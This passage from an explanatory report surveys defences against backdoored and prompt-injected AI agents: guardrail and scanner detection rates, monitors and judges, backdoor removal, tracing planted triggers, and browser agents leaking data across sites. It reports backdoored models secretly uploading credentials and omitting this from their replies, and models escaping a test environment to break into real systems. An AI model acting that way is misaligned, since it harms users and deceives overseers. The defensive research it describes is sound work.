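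| Guardrail model | Direct poisoning: caught | Direct poisoning: false positives | Environment poisoning: caught | Environment poisoning: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian | 0.11% | 0.06% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3Guard | 0.99% | 0.80% | 0% | 0% |
| AprielGuard | 3.19% | 0.62% | 69.3% | 0% |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard | 7.46% | 9.32% | 6.6% | 6.0% |

The guardrail models were almost useless against direct poisoning. GPT-OSS-Safeguard caught the most, but it flagged harmless recordings more often than poisoned ones. AprielGuard's alarms were more informative, but if 1% of the recordings were poisoned, only about one in 20 of its alarms would be real, and it would miss 97% of the poisoned recordings.

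Guardrail models have little to detect in a directly poisoned recording, because the page contains a harmless-looking trigger and no instruction. An environment-poisoned recording still contains the injected instruction, which probably explains why AprielGuard did much better on these recordings. The other three models caught few or none of them, even though the instruction was visible.

Boisvert and colleagues point out that deleting everything AprielGuard flagged would leave more than 370 of the 1,242 environment-poisoned recordings. In their direct-poisoning tests, 225 recordings were enough to have some effect. But a developer could also use the guardrail model to judge the collection as a whole. AprielGuard would have raised about 860 alarms, none of them false, which would be a good reason to discard the whole collection and find out where the instruction came from.

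AprielGuard did much worse on τ-Bench, the customer-service benchmark, where it caught 9.7% of the environment-poisoned recordings and flagged 6.5% of the harmless ones. GPT-OSS-Safeguard flagged about half of the harmless recordings there, because it treated the addresses and card details that fill customer-service conversations as dangerous in themselves.

### Scanning the finished model

A company that downloads a finished model usually has no training data to screen. It can run benchmarks, but they are poor at detecting compromised models. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to upload the user's credentials alongside the requested work when a certain condition held in their context. They also trained clean versions on the same conversations without the poisoned half. Four benchmarks of safety and factual accuracy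 did not reliably separate the two groups, and the poisoned models scored higher on one of them. Matsuoka explains that the condition is almost always absent from ordinary benchmark tasks, so the model behaves normally.

Scanners therefore try to find the trigger itself. Microsoft's scanner, from February 2026, has the most thorough published test. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, built it on the observation that a backdoored model tends to memorise the examples that taught it the backdoor. The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally precedes a user's message and collects 510 outputs, which often contain pieces of those examples. It then searches the outputs for recurring strings and gives each candidate string *x* a score:

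$$
S(x) = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{p \in Q}\bigl(w_1 A(x,p) + w_2 E(x,p) + w_3 D(x,p)\bigr)
$$

Here *Q* is a small set of ordinary prompts *p*, and *w*<sub>1</sub>, *w*<sub>2</sub> and *w*<sub>3</sub> set how much each term counts. All three terms tend to be low when *x* is the trigger:

- *A* measures how much attention the model pays to *x* while processing the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models tend to process a trigger almost separately.
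- *E* measures the randomness of the output, which falls when a trigger forces a particular response.
- *D* measures how likely the model's usual answer remains once *x* is present.

Finally, the scanner adds each of the ten lowest-scoring strings to ordinary prompts. It reports a backdoor if one of them changes the model's behaviour sharply, for example by making the answers to unrelated questions nearly identical.

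The scanner found 36 of 41 backdoors that produced a fixed phrase, in models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. It also found five of six that made a model write insecure code. In one of those five, the string the scanner found did not resemble the real trigger but still more than doubled the rate of vulnerable code. Backdoors often respond to partial or altered triggers, so the scanner can help a defender without recovering the exact text.

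Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. That is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. Two earlier scanners, BAIT and ICLScan, did worse on the same backdoored models. Among those based on Llama 3.1, Microsoft's scanner found 83% of the backdoors, BAIT found 77% and ICLScan found 42%. ICLScan also has to know the malicious behaviour in advance.

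Microsoft's plain-language account of the scanner, *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), recommends using it as one of several defences. The scanner needs the model's files, so customers who can only reach a proprietary model over the internet cannot run it. It works best on fixed triggers that produce fixed outputs, and the tests did not include backdoors that make an agent call a tool. Like a chat test, a scan of the model alone may also miss a rule that depends on a particular tool or a stored memory.

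Microsoft's scanner relies on memorised examples, so it may also fail when the trigger is a topic rather than a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model with such a backdoor. Researchers drew 512 free outputs from the model, and only one related to the backdoor. That output would not have activated it. The researchers used short outputs and a single sampling setting, whereas Microsoft's scanner varies its settings, so the result tests the scanner's premise more than the scanner itself.

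### Other ways to examine a model

Some newer methods need less from the defender. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) presents a way to calculate candidate triggers from a model's weights without running the model. In all 14 ordinary backdoors tested, the top-ranked candidate was part of the actual trigger. Both models tested had fewer than 400 million parameters, so the test needs repeating on models large enough to run a useful agent.

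A scanner can also find most backdoors and still be unable to clear a clean model. Tanveer (2026) tested one on 22 model files in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*. It labelled four of the five backdoored files "backdoored" and the fifth "suspicious", but it also labelled all 17 clean files "suspicious". The "backdoored" label was always right in this test, but the "suspicious" label was almost useless to a defender because 17 of the 18 files that received it were clean.

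Pallakonda and colleagues tried to make poisoned models attempt a malicious upload without its trigger. They gave the models ordinary requests and raised the temperature, a setting that makes output more random. At the highest setting, the poisoned models attempted the upload in 2% to 4% of cases, while clean models never did so in 12,000 trials. At the lowest of those rates, 150 independent requests would give a 96% chance of seeing the upload at least once. However, the researchers recognised the upload by text they already knew, and a defender who didn't know what to look for would need another way to pick out a malicious call.

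They also compared how far each model's weights had moved from the original model's. By their measure, the largest shift was 2.2 times as great in the smaller poisoned model as in its clean counterpart, and 1.5 times as great in the larger one. A model-sharing site could make this comparison only if it knew how the publisher had trained the model and could train a clean counterpart the same way. A false description of the training could mislead the site.

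Investigators may instead start from a known bad action and look for its cause. Qin, Hua and colleagues used the model's internal activity to search for triggers defined by meaning. Their methods worked on simple backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

| Method | What the defender needs | What it assumes about the backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | The model's files | The model memorised examples containing a mostly fixed trigger |
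| Reading the weights alone | The model's files, without running them | Fine-tuning left a readable mark of the trigger |
| High-temperature sampling | The model's files and a way to recognise a malicious call | The action sometimes occurs without the trigger |
| Comparison with a clean counterpart | The original model and the training recipe | Poisoned data moved the weights further than clean data would |
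| Search from a known action | The model's files and knowledge of the action | The trigger has a meaning and is not an arbitrary string |

None of these methods examines an agent's memory store or add-ons, so none would find a dormant rule.

### Watching the model at work

Some detectors read the model's internal activity during a task. Watch the Weights, which Boisvert and colleagues tested, first finds the main directions in which fine-tuning changed the model's weights. It then measures how strongly the model's activity follows those directions on a sample of normal tasks, and raises an alarm when the measurement for a later task falls outside the normal range.

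The method caught every attack on both benchmarks, but it also flagged 97% of harmless τ-Bench tasks and every harmless WebArena task. On τ-Bench, the sample of normal tasks was mostly general tool use, so legitimate airline bookings looked abnormal. On WebArena, the method failed even though the sample came from the same simulated websites. The method relies on a very close match between the sample and the agent's later work, which few owners could guarantee.

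Other researchers have had more success with simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity. Matsuoka cites work in which such classifiers detected that a backdoored model was about to misbehave, without being given the trigger. They ranked a randomly chosen malicious case above a randomly chosen harmless one more than 99% of the time. However, the researchers had planted those backdoors themselves, and a classifier trained on one family of models may not work on another.

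### Judging each action

An owner without access to the model's internals can still use a second model to check whether each action makes sense. Boisvert and colleagues used three versions of GPT-5 for this.

| Judge | WebArena: caught | WebArena: false positives | τ-Bench: caught | τ-Bench: false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | 89.1% | 0% | 87.5% | 59.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 100% | 0% | 0% | 89.2% |
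| GPT-5 | 29.1% | 0% | 23.1% | 34.3% |

GPT-5 mini judged perfectly on WebArena but did worse than chance on τ-Bench, where flagging actions at random at the same overall rate would have caught most of the attacks. Some of the τ-Bench figures match small fractions such as 7 out of 8 and 3 out of 13, so they may be based on few cases. The difference between the benchmarks is still large enough to matter, and the full GPT-5's poor result on WebArena suggests that a more capable model is not necessarily a better judge.

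Boisvert and colleagues attribute the contrast to context. The malicious action, sending data to an outside server, isn't harmful in itself. An agent navigating a website seldom needs to send its user's goal to an unfamiliar address, so the call probably stood out on WebArena. A customer-service agent routinely handles names, addresses and payment details. The judge can distinguish a leak from a legitimate update only with information about what the customer asked for, what the agent has already done and where the data is going.

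Pallakonda and colleagues built a monitor that divides this work between two models. A small classifier reads each tool call in about four milliseconds and rates it as safe, warning or critical. A language model then reads the conversation that led to each critical call and decides whether the user's request justifies the call. The monitor needs no access to the agent's weights, but it must receive every tool call before the call runs.

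On 10,007 command-line calls, the classifier alone caught every malicious call but flagged 16.35% of the legitimate ones. Adding a judge with 2 billion parameters cut the false-positive rate to 1.73% without missing an attack, with an average delay of half a second per call. With GPT-5 nano as the judge, the false-positive rate was 0.67% and the average delay was two seconds.

The perfect detection rate was measured on only one command, which every malicious call contained. The false-positive rate is better supported, since the legitimate calls covered thousands of different commands. However, that rate is 1.73% per call, and agents make many calls. If errors were independent, a task with 20 calls would have a 29% chance of at least one false alarm.

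GPT-5 nano's results in both studies again show the importance of context. In the monitor, it wrongly blocked about 4% of the legitimate calls that the classifier passed to it, but on τ-Bench it flagged 59% of harmless cases. Uploading credentials is unusual while fixing software, whereas using a customer's details is ordinary in a shop. The lunch-ordering agent would be harder still to judge, because an extra lemon cake is a normal purchase and a judge could flag it only with evidence that nobody wanted one.

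A monitor also has to read the calls themselves, because the agent's account of its work may leave out the important part. In the main tests by Pallakonda and colleagues, no reply from a poisoned agent mentioned the upload. When the researchers showed the original model the same call and result, more than 90% of its replies mentioned the upload.

### Removing a backdoor

Huang and colleagues tested a repair in which the defender plants a second backdoor and then removes it through training. This usually disabled the unknown backdoor too. Their experiments also show that a model can still recognise the trigger after it stops performing the malicious action.

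The team could measure detection of the trigger separately from the malicious action because it had trained each backdoored model to write a set phrase between the two. In some cases, after the second backdoor was planted, the model still detected the old trigger but responded with the defender's chosen action instead of the attacker's.

Huang and colleagues then compared two ways of training away the second backdoor. The first taught the model to complete the user's task as though the trigger were absent. The second taught it to acknowledge the trigger, decline the malicious action and carry on. The three models checked after the second kind of training no longer performed the action but still recognised the known trigger every time. The first method disabled the original, unknown backdoor as well somewhat more often, in 21 of 22 cases compared with 14 of 18 for the second. The procedure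 worked nearly as well on models that carried several unknown backdoors, disabling 19 of 21.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar separation between recognition and action in models that switched from English to French or German when a prompt contained a trigger. Some internal features identified these prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. Suppressing certain other features stopped it. A detector that looks for signs of recognition may therefore flag a model that no longer behaves harmfully. Conversely, a model that passes a test of its actions may still recognise the trigger, and later training might conceivably link the trigger to a harmful action again.

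Matsuoka describes removal as "not uniformly hopeless" and cites another method that needs no knowledge of the trigger. This method trains the model to behave well while the defender disturbs its internal activity, and it improved removal in the models tested. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger, which the defender can then use to repair the model.

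Knowing the trigger matters most when the owner wants to confirm that a repair worked. Huang and colleagues could measure their success because they had planted the original backdoors. An owner who has never seen the trigger can confirm only that the second, known backdoor is gone. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) assumes instead that the defender already knows the trigger and how it appears in a prompt, and edits the weights so that the model answers as though the trigger were absent. If a scanner has recovered a working trigger, the owner can test the model with it before and after such a repair, but a successful result would not show whether the model has other backdoors.

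## Can anyone tell who planted the content?

Investigators can often find the page that caused an agent's action if it contains an instruction. A page that contains only a trigger is harder to identify, and its author is harder still. Attribution involves four separate questions:

- Which page caused the action?
- Who put the content on that page?
- Who compromised the agent?
- Who benefits?

The person who plants a rule and the person who activates it can be strangers. Matsuoka points out that a backdoor's trigger is a vulnerability in every copy of the affected model, and its creator can't control who learns it. In the lunch example, a contractor could have altered the office's agent, a prankster who learned the trigger could have edited the menu, and the restaurant could have profited from the cake without knowing about either.

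Someone unconnected to the attacker is less likely to activate a dormant rule in one assistant's memory. The attacker chose the trigger and few other people can discover it, so whoever activates the rule probably planted it or knows the person who did.

### From the action back to the page

An ordinary log lists events in order but doesn't record how they are connected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of research on tracing agents, gives the example of an agent that reads a web page and later sends an email. An investigator can't tell from the log whether the recipient's address came from the page, the user or the model's own reasoning.

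*AgentTracer* (Yao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that works backwards from an action someone has already recognised as suspicious. It finds the user's request that preceded the action, then uses a language model to read the agent's recorded reasoning and link each tool call to the information that prompted it. It also checks whether the request authorised each call's operation and target, and whether the call stayed within any limits the user set. It then traces the unauthorised calls back to their starting point. If that is outside content, such as a web page, the program reports it as the source of a prompt injection.

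The researchers tested AgentTracer on logs of 600 successful injections mixed with 1,800 ordinary requests and 9,000 background tool calls. In 94.17% of cases, AgentTracer found the exact log entry where the malicious text had entered. In a comparison on 100 attacks, it found the entry in 94%, while seven other methods found it in 40% to 76%. One of those methods, NeuroTaint, detected 98% of the attacks but found the source of only 40%.

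AgentTracer would probably do much worse with a trigger, because it relies on the agent's reasoning to connect the page to the action. A compromised agent may never mention the connection, just as the poisoned agents in Pallakonda and colleagues' tests never mentioned their uploads. If the action can't be traced to outside content, AgentTracer's result is that it was not a prompt injection and may have been the agent's own mistake. That would be correct for a page containing only a trigger, but an investigator might wrongly infer that the page played no part.

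Another approach uses the model's internal attention weights, which indicate how much each part of the output draws on each part of the input. *AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) divides the model's context into passages and ranks them by these weights. In one set of tests, the model received 50 passages per question, including false ones the researchers had planted. Depending on the dataset, 89% to 96% of the five top-ranked passages were planted. An earlier method, *TracLLM* (2025), scored 78% to 89% and took about 17 times as long.

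Those tests used five planted passages per question, and AttnTrace returns five passages by default. If only one passage were responsible, at least four of the five returned would not be, so AttnTrace's output is better treated as a list of candidates.

AttnTrace also needs access to the model's internals. For proprietary models, Wang and colleagues substitute a small open model and analyse how it processes the same text. This is reasonable for an injected instruction, which many models would recognise. But the substitute lacks the compromised model's backdoor, so there is no reason to expect its attention to concentrate on the trigger.

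Rerunning the task is a more promising way to identify a trigger. Investigators can change one page, keep everything else the same and see whether the agent still misbehaves. Yao and colleagues warn that this can implicate innocent content, because legitimate information also affects what an agent does. If investigators removed the restaurant's menu, for example, the agent would order nothing, including the cake, whether or not the menu contained a trigger. A better test would substitute a similar menu from another source.

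Investigators also need several runs. If a rule works 80% of the time, the chance that it fails in five independent runs is 0.2<sup>5</sup>, or about one in 3,000. If the agent usually orders the cake with the original menu but never in five runs with the substitute, the original menu is almost certainly the cause. Investigators can then give the original menu to an agent with a different model and an empty memory. If that agent also orders the cake, the menu probably contains an ordinary prompt injection. If it doesn't, they have good reason to examine the first agent for a hidden rule.

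### What identified earlier attackers

Investigators of watering-hole attacks had exploit code, servers and malware to study and still disagreed about who was responsible. RSA linked the VOHO campaign to espionage groups partly because its methods resembled those of two earlier campaigns, Aurora and GhostNet. RSA also cited a script called xKungFoo, the remote-control program Gh0st RAT, control servers in the Hong Kong area and the choice of targets. In the passage of the report that Carr reproduces, RSA blames "APT" (advanced persistent threat), an industry term for skilled and persistent attackers. RSA names no country there, but Carr took the passage as an accusation against China.

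Carr objected that none of this evidence pointed to a particular attacker. Anyone could download the script and Gh0st RAT, and the researchers who investigated GhostNet had declined to blame the Chinese government. Carr considered the location of servers the weakest evidence and thought the targets were too varied to suggest one country's interests. RSA had addressed alternative explanations in only one sentence, acknowledging that the attackers might have planted misleading clues.

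The value of a clue depends on how much more often it appears in the suspect's attacks than in other people's. If *G* is the hypothesis that the suspected group was responsible and *E* is the clue, then

$$
\frac{P(G \mid E)}{P(\text{not } G \mid E)} = \frac{P(G)}{P(\text{not } G)} \times \frac{P(E \mid G)}{P(E \mid \text{not } G)}.
$$

If a tool appears in 90% of the group's attacks and 45% of similar attacks by others, finding it doubles the odds that the group was responsible. Three independent clues of this strength would turn even odds into eight to one. But if the clues are three tools that usually circulate together, finding all of them is little better than finding one, and the odds stay close to two to one. RSA's list may have this problem, since an attacker who copied an earlier campaign could have copied several of its features.

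Carr thought an Eastern European criminal group stealing data to sell was more likely, but this explanation has no better support. Carr's evidence was the same common tools, broad targets and Hong Kong servers, which make criminals plausible but don't point to Eastern Europe.

Similar methods can mislead investigators trying to identify an attacker. According to the slides by RSA's Elisan, investigators at first confused VOHO with Elderwood, another series of watering-hole attacks, which used different servers. Another security company, iSight Partners, connected VOHO to a different campaign that used some of the same servers. Elisan wrote in the slides that the team had "very sound ideas" about who was responsible, but did not name anyone.

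Amazon attributed the fake security checks of 2025 to APT29 without qualification. It published two of the attackers' domain names, a sample of the code they had added to hacked websites and a short comparison with earlier operations. In October 2024, APT29 used domains that imitated AWS to distribute files that connected users to its servers. In June 2025, Google reported that the group was targeting academics and critics of Russia in a phishing campaign involving application passwords. All of these operations relied on tricking people into granting access.

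Amazon found the domains with a search it had designed to find APT29's servers, but it did not disclose the search criteria, which are the central evidence. Outsiders can check whether their computers contacted the two domains, but they can't confirm from the published material who registered them. A search for servers that resemble APT29's might also find an imitator's. Amazon may well have had stronger evidence, since it had hosted some of the servers, but readers of the announcement have to trust its judgement.

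Attackers sometimes plant misleading clues. A campaign that began in November 2025 used manipulated search results to distribute malware disguised as Microsoft Teams. The malware contained Cyrillic text, but the security company ReliaQuest attributed it with high confidence to Silver Fox, a Chinese group, partly because its servers overlapped with those of earlier campaigns. Ashmore and Glue reached the same conclusion in *Black Hole of Trust*, a report from the security company NCC Group, after finding an unprotected control panel where the group tracked downloads. Adding text in another language is much easier than borrowing another group's servers.

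### What a planted sentence leaves behind

Activation content may be only text, which is the easiest kind of evidence to fake. Investigators may have only the account that posted it, the page's edit history and the hosting company's records. The website or its host holds this evidence, so the agent's owner may need their cooperation or a court order to see it. Even then, the account may be disposable and its network address may belong to an anonymising service.

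The wording of planted content is rarely distinctive enough to identify its author. Khodayari and colleagues found one injection template on 373 sites and another on 1,018. A trigger that is an ordinary feature of a menu would be even less useful for identifying who planted it.

Khodayari and colleagues also classified the injections in Common Crawl, the public web archive, by who had apparently introduced them.

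| Apparent source | Injections | Pages | Sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site operator | 9,731 (80.6%) | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributor of hosted content, such as a job listing | 2,124 (17.6%) | 2,058 | 25 |
| User, in a comment or post | 220 (1.8%) | 127 | 81 |

Counting each site once reduces the operators' share to 63% and raises the share of user comments to 28%. An investigator with one suspicious site should therefore give the possibility of an outside author more weight than 1.8%.

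These figures are for prompt injections, which people often put on their own sites. Someone planting activation content would have more reason to use another person's site, so the proportions could be very different.

A site's owner may also have had nothing to do with text in the operator category. More than half of the injections in that category were in technical fields that a web server sends with a page. An ordinary commenter can't change those fields, which is good evidence that whoever wrote the injections controlled the server, but a hacker who had broken in would control it too. The hackers behind VOHO had this kind of control over a bank's website. The content can also come from a supplier, as it did on sites that loaded Plerdy's hijacked analytics script.

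Web archives can help establish when the text appeared. The Internet Archive had copies of 89% to 95% of the affected pages from within a week of each date that Khodayari and colleagues checked. Comparing successive copies can narrow the period in which someone added the text, so the site's owner has fewer login and editing records to search.

### Who compromised the agent, and who benefits?

Evidence of who compromised the agent is in its model files, memory store or add-ons, not on the page. For example, if the installed model differs from the publisher's original, someone altered it after publication. If the two are identical, any backdoor in the weights was already there at release, though the publisher may not have known about it.

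An agent can cause harm without anyone having compromised it. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of their actions. Matsuoka found no sign of a backdoor or a prompt injection in the incident, and no human had directed the individual steps. The models were pursuing the goal of the test by means its designers had not intended. Investigators who assume from the start that an agent has a hidden rule could spend months looking for an attacker who doesn't exist.

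The beneficiary can be just as hard to identify. RSA never learned what VOHO's operators wanted. Gragido told Lemos that the company inferred espionage from their targets. If Carr was right that criminals intended to sell the data, the buyers might have had no part in the attack.

An agent's action may provide a better lead if it sends money or files to someone, because investigators can try to trace the recipient, whereas deleting files leaves no recipient to trace. Even a clear benefit is weak evidence of guilt, because the restaurant earns money from every unwanted cake, including any that an agent orders when its hidden rule is triggered by accident.

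### The records an operator needs

Most of this evidence is available only if the agent's operator saved it beforehand. The table lists the records that Matsuoka recommends, the inputs that AgentTracer requires and the copies of pages needed to rerun a task.

| Record | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|
| The content the agent received, with its address, the time and how the agent identified itself to the site | Which page was involved, and whether the site showed agents a different version |
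| The user's request, the system prompt, any available reasoning, and every tool call and result | How the page could have led to the action |
| Versions and cryptographic hashes (digital fingerprints) of the model, harness, add-ons and tool descriptions | Whether someone altered a component, and how to rebuild the agent for a rerun |
| The origin, author and date of each memory entry, and any earlier entries it came from | When and how a dormant rule entered the memory |
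| Decisions to allow or block an action, and the network addresses the agent contacted | What the agent attempted, and who may have received money or data |

The agent must not be able to change these records. In an example from Yao and colleagues, an injected instruction makes an agent register an attacker's access key and then clear its own working memory. AgentTracer can reconstruct the attack only because the log survives. Matsuoka recommends storage that the model cannot reach and that allows new entries but no changes to old ones.

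Saving the text of web pages takes little space. An agent operation that reads 2,000 pages a day, at 2,500 tokens a page and about four bytes a token, would produce 20 megabytes a day, or roughly 7 gigabytes a year. Privacy is a bigger problem, because the requests and tool results may contain customers' details. The operator has to restrict who can read the logs and decide how long to keep them.

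Old logs can reveal incidents that the victims missed. After the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic reviewed 141,006 of its own past test runs and found six in which its models had compromised real organisations' systems. According to Matsuoka, two of the organisations Anthropic contacted had not noticed. A rule can lie dormant for months, so the record of where a memory came from should last at least as long as the memory.

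The planted text may be gone within months, and the site may delete its login records on its own schedule. Operators should save a copy of a page once they suspect it, and ask the site's owner to preserve the account details, edit history and server logs.

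## Did the browser's separation of websites carry over to agents?

An owner who cannot recognise a compromised agent, or find out who planted the content that triggered it, can still limit what the agent can do. Browsers have enforced one such limit, the same-origin policy, since 1995, according to the University of Washington. It stops a script from one website reading another website's data. The policy did not carry over to agents, because an agent can read one site and type into another without any script, and in tests attackers' pages often got agents to do this. Researchers have built replacements that work well in the laboratory, but these were designed to stop prompt injection, and some of the protection is lost if the agent itself is compromised.

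### What the policy stops

An origin consists of three parts of a web address: the scheme (such as http or https), the host name and the port number, which identifies a service on the server. For a page *w*, the origin is

$$
o(w) = (\text{scheme}(w),\ \text{host}(w),\ \text{port}(w)).
$$

Two pages share an origin only if their scheme, host and port all match. As *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates, switching from http to https, dropping the "www" or changing the port is enough to make a different origin.

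Suppose an employee of the lunch-ordering office has the office's bank account open in one tab and a restaurant's menu in another. If a script on the menu page tries to read the account balance, the browser blocks the attempt because the script and the bank's page have different origins. The browser also blocks this if the restaurant embeds the bank's page in a frame, a window inside one page that shows another. The employee can still copy the balance and paste it into the restaurant's order form, because the same-origin policy does not restrict what people do deliberately.

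Now suppose the office's agent does both jobs. It reads the balance to check the lunch budget, then opens the menu and fills in the order form. The balance is still in its context, so the agent can type it into the box for delivery notes. The browser doesn't block this, because no script has tried to read the bank's page and the browser treats the agent's typing like an employee's.

### Old flaws in new browsers

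In January 2026, the security company Trail of Bits described attacks on several browsers with built-in agents. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* leaves out the products' names because the vendors declined to coordinate the disclosure. It divides an agent's surroundings into four trust zones:

- the chat context, which holds the conversation and the agent's working state;
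- outside servers, usually the ones that run the model;
- the websites the user visits, each a separate zone with its own private data;
- the wider internet, including attackers' sites.

An agent's tools move data between these zones. Trail of Bits sorts the risky movements into four classes.

| Class of violation | Movement of data | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Injection | From the wider internet into the chat | The agent reads a stranger's page |
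| Context in | From the user's websites into the chat | The agent reads the user's email |
| Reverse context in | From the chat into the user's websites or browser records | The agent logs the user in to an account |
| Context out | From the chat to the wider internet | The agent opens an address that contains data from the chat |

Each movement can be part of ordinary work, and the worst attacks combined several. With injection alone, the researchers made an agent claim that Yuri Gagarin was the first man on the moon. By combining injection with context out, they leaked the contents of a chat. When they added context in, an attacker's page could obtain data from another website where the user was logged in.

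Trail of Bits compares these attacks to two old kinds of web attack. In cross-site scripting, an attacker gets a trusted page to run the attacker's code. In cross-site request forgery, an attacker's page makes the browser send a request to a site where the user is logged in. The company gave no success rates, so its work shows that the flaws exist but not how often an attack would succeed. Activation content would change only the first step. The stranger's page would supply a trigger instead of an instruction, and the data would move through the same tools.

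As a remedy, Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to the whole chat. The browser would keep a list *L* of the origins of every page and file loaded into the chat, and the list would determine where the agent could send requests:

$$
\text{permitted destinations} =
\begin{cases}
\text{any site} & \text{if } L \text{ is empty},\\
\text{only } o & \text{if } L = \{o\},\\
\text{none} & \text{if } L \text{ has two or more origins}.
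\end{cases}
$$

The last line is there because nobody can tell which of several origins influenced the model's output. The rule would keep the bank balance out of the restaurant's order form, but it would also block the order, since the chat would already contain both sites. Trail of Bits recommends treating a web search as several origins. Taken literally, that would stop an agent from searching for restaurants and then opening one of the results in the same chat. The rule suits work on a single site much better than the research tasks people often use agents for.

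### Seven browsers compared

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) tested seven products in January and February 2026. They built pages about the animals a fictional Alice likes. The outer page mentioned cats and an embedded frame mentioned horses, so an agent that answered "cats and horses" must have read both. They tested ChatGPT Atlas with and without its Agent Mode, which lets it operate websites.

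| Browser agent | Reads embedded frames from other sites | Reads tabs from other sites | Types into a page when the user asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas | No | Only through chat memory | Asks to switch to Agent Mode |
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes |
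| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords |

Atlas in Agent Mode, Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet could all read across the boundary between websites and type what they read into a page. Edge's agent could read other tabs freely but could not type into a page, which blocked the most obvious way to leak the data. Firefox was the most restrictive, because its agent received only the text of the outer page, and only after the user clicked a button to summarise it.

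Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated the full attack on Atlas. A page with injected instructions got the agent to include the contents of an embedded frame from another site in its summary, then enter the summary into a form that sent it to the page's owner. In a second attack, the frame took data from the page around it. The second attack is more worrying because many pages carry advertisements in frames, while sites with private data now rarely let other sites embed them.

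The researchers found no working injection for the other three products. In a basic test, they asked each agent to follow whatever instructions a page contained. Atlas in Agent Mode complied and the other three refused. The researchers deliberately used simple instructions, and they point out that others regularly find new injections for these products. They conclude that the same-origin policy in such browsers is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

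Some of the agents had other abilities that a web page's script lacks. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the screen showed only as dots. Claude for Chrome could also run code inside a frame from another site, because it is a browser extension with access to every page. The researchers had turned on a setting that let it act without asking each time, so its results apply to one of its riskier configurations. All seven products may have changed since February.

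Information also crossed between sites through old conversations. When the researchers asked Comet what Alice liked, it listed animals from pages it had visited earlier on different sites. Roesner told the University of Washington that some agents mixed information from different origins, probably while compressing their memories. An agent could then lose the record of which site a false memory came from, and a defence that sorts data by origin needs that record.

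Brave, Google and Microsoft engaged with the findings, while OpenAI declined the report because it did not include a complete prompt injection attack. Roesner and Kohlbrenner tell users that Brave, Edge and Firefox have fewer agent features but stronger security.

### How often data crossed

Wang and colleagues measured how often agents carry data between sites. Their benchmark, SOPBench, has ten kinds of page with private data, such as bank accounts, email and pharmacy records, and five kinds of page where the data might end up, which imitate X, Discord, GitHub, Reddit and Google Forms. In each run, the agent first does an ordinary task that involves the private data. It then does a second ordinary task on another site, where an attacker has added an instruction to disclose the data. A run counts as a violation only if the agent writes exactly the data the attacker wanted.

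The results depended heavily on the destination. BrowserOS, an open-source browser running on GPT-5.4, disclosed the data in an average of 20% of runs on the imitation Reddit pages and 98% on the imitation forms. Forms exist to collect information, so a request for personal details probably looks normal there. When the researchers used another model to refine the injected text, the average for Reddit rose to just over 50%.

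The commercial browsers had no better protection. Wang and colleagues had to operate them by hand, so they tested each of the 50 pairs of sites only three times. Atlas disclosed the data in 99 of the 150 runs (66%), and Comet running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 92 (61%). These rates are far above the 3.9% obedience rate Khodayari and colleagues found with injections from the live web, probably because SOPBench's attackers knew which data the agent had just handled and tailored the request to the page.

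Some data also crossed between sites without an attacker. Wang and colleagues put a private page in a frame on another site and asked BrowserOS to summarise everything on the page and write the summary into a text box. The agent copied private data from the frame every time, largely because the user had asked for a summary of everything visible. When the agent visited the two sites one after the other with no injection present, the researchers saw it leak no data between them.

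Wang and colleagues also tested five programs that look for injected instructions. None had both a low rate of missed attacks and a low false-positive rate. One of the best, WebSentinel, missed at most 1% of the altered pages but flagged 6% to 44% of clean ones, depending on the type of site.

### How SOPGuard restores the rule

SOPGuard, a system by the same team, checks where data came from instead of looking for instructions. It works in five steps:

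1. **Keep a database.** Alongside the agent's ordinary history, SOPGuard stores pieces of data, the origins they came from and any earlier pieces they depend on.
2. **Label what the agent reads.** When the agent reads a page, SOPGuard saves the content with the page's origin.
3. **Pass the labels on.** When the agent produces something new, such as a summary or an average, SOPGuard asks the agent's model which saved pieces it used. The new piece inherits all their origins.
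4. **Compare before writing.** When the agent is about to type text into a page, SOPGuard looks for the text in the database. If it finds no match, it repeats step 3 for that text. It then compares the text's origins with the page's.
5. **Ask the user.** If any origin differs, SOPGuard pauses the action, names the two sites and continues only if the user approves.

For a new piece of data *r*, let *J*<sub>*r*</sub> be the set of saved pieces that the agent used and *O*<sub>*j*</sub> the origins of piece *j*. Step 3 gives *r* the origins

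$$
O_r = \bigcup_{j \in J_r} O_j.
$$

If the lunch agent divides the bank balance by the number of employees, the result inherits the bank's origin, and the agent triggers a warning when it types that figure into the restaurant's form. A list of dishes taken only from the menu has the restaurant's origin, so the agent can enter it without a warning.

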